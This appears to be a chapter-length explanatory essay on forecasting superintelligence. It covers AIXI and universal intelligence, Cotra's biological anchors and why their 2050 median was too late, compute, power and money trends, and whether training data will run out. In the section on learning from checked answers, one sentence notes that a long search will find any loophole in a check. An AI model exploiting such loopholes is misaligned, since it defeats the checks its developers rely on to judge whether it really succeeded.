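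The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a ball with the mass and volume of a brain (1.5 kilograms and 1.5 litres), the limit is about 3 × 10^42 bits. Sharma estimates the brain's actual memory at around 10^15 bytes, or roughly 10^16 bits.

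The speed of light is the only one of these limits that engineers already have to work around. It restricts how large a machine can be and still act as one mind. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. But its processors would go through about three million cycles while waiting for a message from the far side, so it might work more like an organisation than a single mind.

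### The most intelligent agent in theory

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do, but not how well the machine uses it. For that there is a mathematical ceiling, the universal AI that Genewein and colleagues place above ASI. It goes with a definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built from an informal idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is a score:

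Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
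- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a program can describe.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and no strategy does better. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same guess wins 18% of the time, while an agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads wins 81%. Because the score covers both kinds of coin, it rewards agents that learn.

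The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of program. Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because an intelligent person picks the simpler of two rules that fit the same data. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

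Hutter's imaginary agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and initially gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI is optimal almost by construction, since it maximises the same weighted average that the score measures. An agent specialised for a particular environment can still beat it there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that AIXI and the score must share a reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure a program's length.

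No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that describes an environment, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always do that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that this makes the score impossible to compute too. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that approximates the score by sampling random programs from a simple reference machine, and agents expected to be more intelligent did score higher. Programs can also approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need enormous increases in compute for modest gains.

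Hutter himself co-wrote the most damaging criticism, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It shows that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and it calls the intelligence score "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that very simple environments almost completely determine the score. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 in an environment with a 10-bit program and a perfect 1 in one with a 20-bit program, while another earns 0.6 and 0. The second agent scores higher across these two environments, about 0.00059 to 0.00049, despite failing completely at the more complex task.

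AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and a world containing AIXI isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that a recent extension of the theory deals with this. They also argue that pretraining resembles the predicting half of AIXI, so today's methods might reach superintelligence without hitting a theoretical barrier, though they admit the argument is incomplete. The argument is some evidence that superintelligence is possible, but the theory can't be used to estimate how far below the ceiling people or current models are, or when superintelligence might be built.

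### Perfect thinking, imperfect results

Gödel's theorem and the halting problem would put some answers beyond even a superintelligence, although it could still work out whether a great many particular programs will stop. Genewein and colleagues concede that such limits rarely show whether a superintelligence could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole brain.

Many practical problems have an exact answer that takes too long to find by checking every possibility. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 possible routes. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer checked one route per operation, checking them all would take about 300 billion times the age of the universe. But a good route can be found without checking every one. The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route through 1.9 million of the world's cities and towns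 that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

Even the worst case may be easier than it looks. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem of this type exactly, but this is unproven. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size.

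Chaos is harder to get around, because small errors in a chaotic system such as the weather grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and the smallest errors actually grow faster. A superintelligence probably couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but it could predict the month's average temperature fairly well, because the average depends much less on which days storms arrive.

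Imperfect measurement limits any mind that has to learn about the world through instruments. If a laboratory balance makes random errors of about 1 milligram, even a superintelligence couldn't get a more precise weight from a single reading. The average of 10,000 independent readings, however, is typically off by only about 0.01 milligrams. Averaging won't help if the balance always reads a milligram too high, but weighing an object of known mass would reveal the fault.

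## Estimating the computing power needed and the supply

Forecasters can estimate when an AI system could be built by comparing the compute needed to train it with the growing supply of compute. Supply is easier to estimate, because companies publish their spending and data centres are visible in satellite photographs. Estimates of the compute needed are mostly educated guesses.

### Cotra's biological anchors

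In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. That usually gave a date between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought they had left out most of the computing power needed, which goes into finding the right program through training. Her 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, tried to estimate how much computing power that search would take.

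Cotra's forecast was about "transformative AI" rather than superintelligence. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told the podcast host Filan (2021) that this meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She thought many copies of a virtual worker, able to do remote jobs about as well and as cheaply as people, would be enough. She forecast the year in which a developer could afford the compute to train such a model.

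She assumed that the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second and that a transformative model would need ten times as much. The model could probably do without some of the brain's abilities, which would reduce the requirement by a factor of about ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (a camera is still worse than an eye in most ways), so she increased the requirement by a factor of about 100.

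The size of a model doesn't determine how much training it needs, so Cotra used six "anchors", each a different guess at what training a mind involves. Epoch AI summarises her central figures and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | What training resembles | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
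| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

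These figures involved a lot of judgment, as the lifetime anchor shows. A brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra's figure is 10,000 times higher, partly to allow for the inefficiency of human designs. She also reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, a project the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI already. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a tiny worm.

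The "horizon" in the neural network anchors is the amount of experience a model needs before training can measure whether a change to its weights helped. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company might need months of simulated experience to show whether a single decision was good. That experience takes compute, and moving from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the amount needed by 100,000. Cotra considered the choice of horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Her full range of estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

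She projected three trends to turn the estimate of FLOP needed into dates. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

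### What went wrong with the 2050 median

That date now looks much too late, although most of the model held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute. Her big mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%. Mostly for that reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

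A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times that. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would close the gap in about 21 years. At 10.7-fold growth they need 11, which gives 2031. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025.)

Cotra had relied on a study that found the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test more easily than to general ability. That was reasonable, but she should have raised the rate instead, because AlexNet was an old and easy target by then and methods were improving much faster on the hardest tasks. She admitted at the time that she had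 done "very little research" on this part.

Some critics had anticipated problems with Cotra's forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the falling price of chips, and briefly noted that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the forecast assumed. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because she had entered key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges.

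Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He expected some new method to make the anchors irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. No such method has appeared so far, but his expectation of an earlier date now looks more accurate than Cotra's median. Dropping the strangest anchors barely changes Cotra's answer, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel.

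Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI that speeds up research, gave 2043. With more recent growth rates, the same model gives 2030. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts from that January too conservative and put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of the year.

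### Why nobody has an accepted figure for superintelligence

All six anchors estimate the compute needed for a system about as capable as a person. Nature has no superintelligence to measure, and nobody knows how to extend the estimates to one. Going from a system that matches a median worker to one that outperforms whole research fields might take ten times the compute or a billion times, depending on how ability grows with effective compute.

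The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder from the length of programming tasks that models can complete, without using the brain as a reference. This has the advantage of relying on measurements of real AI systems, but an automated coder would still be far less capable than a superintelligence.

Superintelligence may need no bigger training run than AGI does, because enough fast copies of an AGI might amount to an ASI, a possibility Genewein and colleagues find hard to deny. The question would then be how many copies the world's chips can run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. If the first AGI needs about as much hardware to run as today's models, there may be enough for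 a very large workforce of copies as soon as it is trained. Having the hardware would not ensure that such a workforce could coordinate well enough to outdo human organisations.

### Three growth rates

DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for the compute a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. If tenfold growth continued for a decade, effective compute would increase by a factor of 10^10. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, the world could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

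Recent data support the hardware factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, finds that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. It barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as companies switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

The investment factor fits the leading AI companies better than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025, close to the 3.75-fold that DeepMind's first two factors imply. But the giant cloud companies that build most of the data centres have raised their capital spending by only about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth that Epoch AI measures in the computing power of new AI chips.

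The algorithmic factor is the least certain. The AlexNet study that misled Cotra implies a yearly factor of 1.7, later work on images and language gives about 3, and a newer comparison across many tests gives 6. If each tripling took two years instead of one, the yearly factor would be 1.73 (the square root of 3), which happens to be close to the AlexNet figure.

| Assumption | Factors | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
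|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's rates | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25, rounded to 10 | 10 billion |
| Spending grows 70% a year | 1.5 × 1.7 × 3 | 7.7 | 700 million |
| Algorithms improve at half the pace | 1.5 × 2.5 × 1.73 | 6.5 | 130 million |
| Spending stays flat | 1.5 × 1 × 3 | 4.5, rounded to 4 | 1 million |
| Flat spending and half-pace algorithms | 1.5 × 1 × 1.73 | 2.6 | 14,000 |

Even a million-fold gain would make very expensive computing jobs affordable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The flat case also understates growth in the first few years, because companies would still be adding new chips to the ones they already have. If purchases of compute had been growing 3.75-fold a year and spending then froze, the total stock would still double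 in the following year, before its growth slowed towards 1.5-fold a year.

### Electric power

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's power use grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits.

So far, builders have kept up. They can build a gigawatt site in about two years, and the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, because chips also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, the usual yardstick. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million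 by January 2028. Staying on trend would require about 6 million by then, so the record will fall behind unless someone builds a larger site.

The trend can't last a decade. Suppose AI uses 30 gigawatts now. If new computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, AI's demand for power grows about 1.8-fold a year. In about eight years it would equal the world's entire present electricity supply, which averages roughly 3,500 gigawatts. At the 3.75-fold rate in DeepMind's calculation, this would take less than five years, and by the tenth year AI would need about 160 times today's supply. The figure of 10 billion is a useful illustration of compounding, but it isn't a sensible forecast for 2036 unless algorithms improve much faster than they have or energy production changes radically.

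### Chips and memory

Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in producing AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Making the processors themselves was less of a constraint. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. These shortages tend to ease once manufacturers build more factories, though a new factory takes years.

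The supply of computing power can still rise suddenly. Shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Counting only FLOP can also miss improvements in other parts of the hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

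### Networks and the length of a training run

During a training run, chips must constantly exchange results. As a model grows, moving data between chips, or between a chip and its memory, can take longer than the calculations, and adding chips then helps less and less. Genewein and colleagues expect this to cause diminishing returns unless new hardware or better networks speed up data movement. Concentrating chips at one site helps, which is one reason the single-site record matters for training. Running millions of separate agents depends much less on fast connections, because most of them don't need to exchange data every fraction of a second.

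Developers can also train for longer, but only up to a point, because a run that starts earlier begins with worse chips and older methods. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a five-month run that starts seven months later than a twelve-month run, and ends on the same day, has about four times as much effective compute per month and about 70% more in total. The ideal length is one year divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which is five months at this rate and about eight if spending stays flat. Developers can loosen this limit by adding chips partway through, but going from three months to eight is still a one-time gain of less than threefold.

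The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. If Colossus 2 ran at 40% of its peak for 100 days, it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 needed.

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. This is about 40 times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. Reaching it in four years would take growth of 2.5-fold a year, which is well below the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute and also below the growth of the largest sites. The forecast looks on course, provided that someone funds such a run.

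### Money

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers' capital spending on AI would reach nearly $700 billion this year, and that this wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's broader estimate of the industry's spending is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so $1 trillion would pay for about 26 of them.

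The companies that use compute are raising their spending faster than the companies that build it. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

If AI investment grew 2.5-fold a year from a base of $1 trillion, it would reach $39 trillion in 2030 and $98 trillion in 2031, close to the world's current annual output. At 70% a year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, which is conceivable only if AI is earning enormous sums by then. The five largest builders were already on course to spend more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so further growth depends on borrowing or new revenue. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's finances suggests that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it offers little evidence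 about 2030.

The leading labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while, as they take a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI concludes that this pace can't continue without an economic transformation, but its dashboard describes the main trends as "set to continue through 2030". Both can be right, because the labs can keep increasing their share for a few more years.

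### When supply would reach each anchor

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 12 times the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, yet the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so that anchor was probably too low.

The table below starts from Grok 4 and shows when training runs would reach the others. One column assumes effective compute grows tenfold a year throughout. The other slows to fourfold growth a year in mid-2030, as if spending stopped rising then. Before they diverge, both columns imply a physical training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the same size as in Epoch AI's forecast.

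| Anchor | Tenfold growth throughout | Fourfold growth from mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2042 |

Anchors that make up 55% of Cotra's weighting therefore come within reach between 2028 and 2031. The dates in the later rows are much less reliable. The 2042 date requires algorithms about 30 billion times as efficient as those of 2020, and Cotra assumed that such gains would eventually run out.

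Affordable compute also doesn't guarantee a working system. Developers may lack the training data, or a brain-sized network may need something other than more training. On the other hand, many specialised models together might transform the economy before any single model could. None of these dates is for superintelligence, which could need much more compute.

### If superintelligence needs 100 times as much

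Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a simple way to estimate the extra wait. Suppose researchers have worked out how to build an AGI, and later a superintelligence, but have to wait for enough hardware. The number of years from the first point until there is enough for a superintelligence is:

ln(Q / F) / g

Here Q is the compute a superintelligence needs divided by the compute an AGI needs. The headroom, F, is the compute available when the AGI software is ready divided by the compute the AGI needs. The continuously compounded growth rate of effective physical compute is g. Burtsev sets Q at 100 and g at 0.25 a year, only as illustrations. With no headroom (F = 1), the wait is ln(100)/0.25, or about 18 years.

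If the world has twice the compute that an AGI needs, the wait falls to about 16 years, and with eight times as much it falls to 10. If it has only three quarters of what an AGI needs, the AGI arrives about a year late and the wait for superintelligence is almost 20 years. Research continues during these waits, so they delay superintelligence only if they last longer than the research. In the scenario Burtsev uses, software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Having eight times the compute an AGI needs therefore causes no delay, while having twice as much adds about four years.

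A rate of 0.25 a year is 28% annual growth, far below the industry's recent rates. Better hardware alone, at 1.5-fold a year, would deliver 100 times the compute in about 11 years. That would take five years at the 2.5-fold annual rate at which new chip capacity has been growing, and two years at DeepMind's tenfold rate, which includes better algorithms. For the wait to last 18 years, the build-out would therefore have to nearly collapse, perhaps because investors lose patience or governments restrict it.

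No one knows the value of Q, but the wait depends on its logarithm, so a large error in Q causes a much smaller error in the wait. With no headroom, raising Q from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the wait, while cutting growth from tenfold a year to 28% a year makes the wait nine times as long.

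## Checking whether training data will run out

A developer with enough chips and electricity still needs training data, and pretraining uses mostly text that people wrote. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that each year web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. If that gap stops models from improving, forecasts based on compute alone will be too early.

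### Why bigger models need more text

Developers measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights), so the same amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more.

DeepMind looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models of different sizes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that when a model doubles in size, its training text should double too. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

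L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text exactly. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D is the penalty for too little text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experimental results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of text to parameters almost the same at every scale.

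DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained with the same compute on about a quarter of the text. Under the rule, a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute should have 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of training text. The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, the text needed doubles every year.

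Other groups have found the same equal scaling, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions evidence that better text lowers the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters. Many developers go far above 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. This "overtraining" uses up text faster.

### A forecast of when the text runs out

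*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) compares the stock of public human text with the amount that training runs use. It estimates that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages with 7,000 bytes of text each, and that a token is four bytes. These figures imply a stock of about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

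Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10–40% of it without hurting performance, and that training on this portion several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much text. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 15-trillion-token dataset would grow to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The full model also accounts for limits on compute. Its median date for using up the stock is 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. If models are overtrained by a factor of five, the date moves up to 2027.

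In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised that forecast after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm.

Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress at once either, because developers could keep enlarging their models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could use up to 100 times more compute this way before the gains level off. If compute quadruples each year, a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years.

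### What has happened since 2024

The datasets that developers disclose have fallen behind the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At that rate, datasets would reach 36 trillion tokens a year later and about 100 trillion by mid-2026. Epoch AI's figure for Alibaba's Qwen3 is 36 trillion, which matches the trend, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports just over 32 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) only 12.5 trillion. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it probably derived that figure from the model's training compute, so the total may include repeated or model-written text. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their totals secret.

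The text has lasted partly because developers now spend their compute differently. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which rely on selected data and reinforcement learning, have started to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more. This shift departs from the existing trends that Villalobos and colleagues had assumed would continue.

Meanwhile, AI writes much of the new text online. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found signs of AI writing on 10% of them, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

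### Images, video and private messages

Pictures and video contain information that people rarely write down, such as how a cloth folds when someone drops it. Counting an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Even if all of it were as useful as good text, it would multiply the effective stock of training data by only 6.5. With data use growing 2.4-fold a year, the added data would last a little over two years.

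Social media platforms together hold roughly another quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps hold about the same. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would gravely violate privacy, and rival companies each own part of the data. Paying people to write more wouldn't add much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

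### Reading the same text again

A model doesn't absorb everything in a text the first time, so it can learn from repeated passes even though they add no new information. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to four passes, after which the gains shrink quickly. Eventually the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

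Kim and colleagues studied how well a developer with unlimited compute could train a model on a fixed amount of text, in their case only 200 million tokens. To discourage memorising, they penalised large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method, even with repeated passes over the text, would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, a gain of that size would postpone the shortage by almost two years.

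Kim and colleagues' trend lines suggest that the result will hold for the largest models, but this is uncertain because Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a newer study, still tests no more than 3 billion tokens, and warns that the best settings can require too many consecutive training steps to be practical.

### Text written by models

Models can generate plenty of text to train on. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. But a model's unedited output contains only what the model has already learned, along with its mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that performance deteriorates badly when each generation of models trains on text from the one before, an effect called model collapse. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes how the errors compound.

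When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first, as *Technohybridism* (2026) notes in summarizing the finding. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains only on 1,000 documents written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact, in which case no later model can recover it.

The damage depends heavily on whether generated data replaces real data or is added to it. A simple example is a "model" that estimates an average from a set of measurements. If each generation discards the old data and uses an equally large set generated from the previous estimate, the expected squared error doubles by the second generation and reaches ten times the original by the tenth. If each generation instead keeps the real measurements and everything generated since, the error is multiplied by 1 +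 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to many other statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that keeping the real data avoids collapse, and disputes earlier claims that this only delays collapse. Developers are closer to the case where data accumulates, because old web pages remain available when new ones appear.

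Even so, the tenth generation in the averaging example is 55% worse than the first, which used only real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that some harm generally remains unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because one is asking whether the damage grows without limit and the other whether there is any damage.

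Synthetic text is more useful when something improves it. For *From Data to Device* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite low-quality German web pages in the style of textbooks and blogs. Small models trained on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. Rewriting makes more of the existing stock usable, but the rewriting model learns nothing new from it. Developers also still need fresh human data. *Technohybridism* cites 2023 work by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which quality or diversity progressively declined when each generation of models got too little fresh data.

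### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no text contains, because the information comes from checking the model's own attempts. A program can do this by running the model's code or verifying its proof. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information on average, and less than a tenth of a bit if the model passes only 1% of the time. Developers therefore need a lot of compute and problems of suitable difficulty.

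AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess this way. Given a position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network trains to predict the search's choice and the game's winner, so its suggestions improve. The next search starts from those better suggestions and finds even better moves.

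Language models can do something similar with mathematics. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts. In 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which a checker can pick out. Developers train the next model on the correct solutions, turning compute into training data. That model might then succeed 30% of the time and occasionally solve harder problems that its predecessor couldn't. Genewein and colleagues think that conversations with millions or billions of users could supply more data of this kind, slightly beyond what the current model can produce unaided.

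If the model never solves a problem, there is nothing to train on, so developers need problems that get harder gradually. They also need a check that the model can't get around, because a long search will find any loophole. Mathematics, programming and games offer such checks, but many other fields don't.

### Simulation

A simulator computes the consequences of known rules, including consequences that nobody has noticed, and produces more experience when given more compute. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The tasks had simple rules, and most of the difficulty came from the behaviour of other agents.

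But a model can't learn a rule from a simulator if the designers left it out, and it may learn the simulator's errors as if they were facts. An agent that practises management on simulated employees may not learn to manage real ones. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it. Real-world experiments take time, which is also the difficulty with the proposed way past the abstraction barrier.

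### Does ability rise when human text doesn't?

A reader can test this without predicting which substitute for human text will work best, by checking whether newer models outperform older ones trained on similar amounts of human text. The test problems should be new, so that no model has trained on the answers, and some should be tasks that a computer can't grade.

Early results are encouraging for fields where answers can be checked reliably. Disclosed datasets have barely grown since April 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the recent improvement to post-training and extra computation when models are used. AI has since produced results such as a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. This isn't a clean test, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how much human text its models were trained on. There is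 less evidence about ordinary office work, where even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

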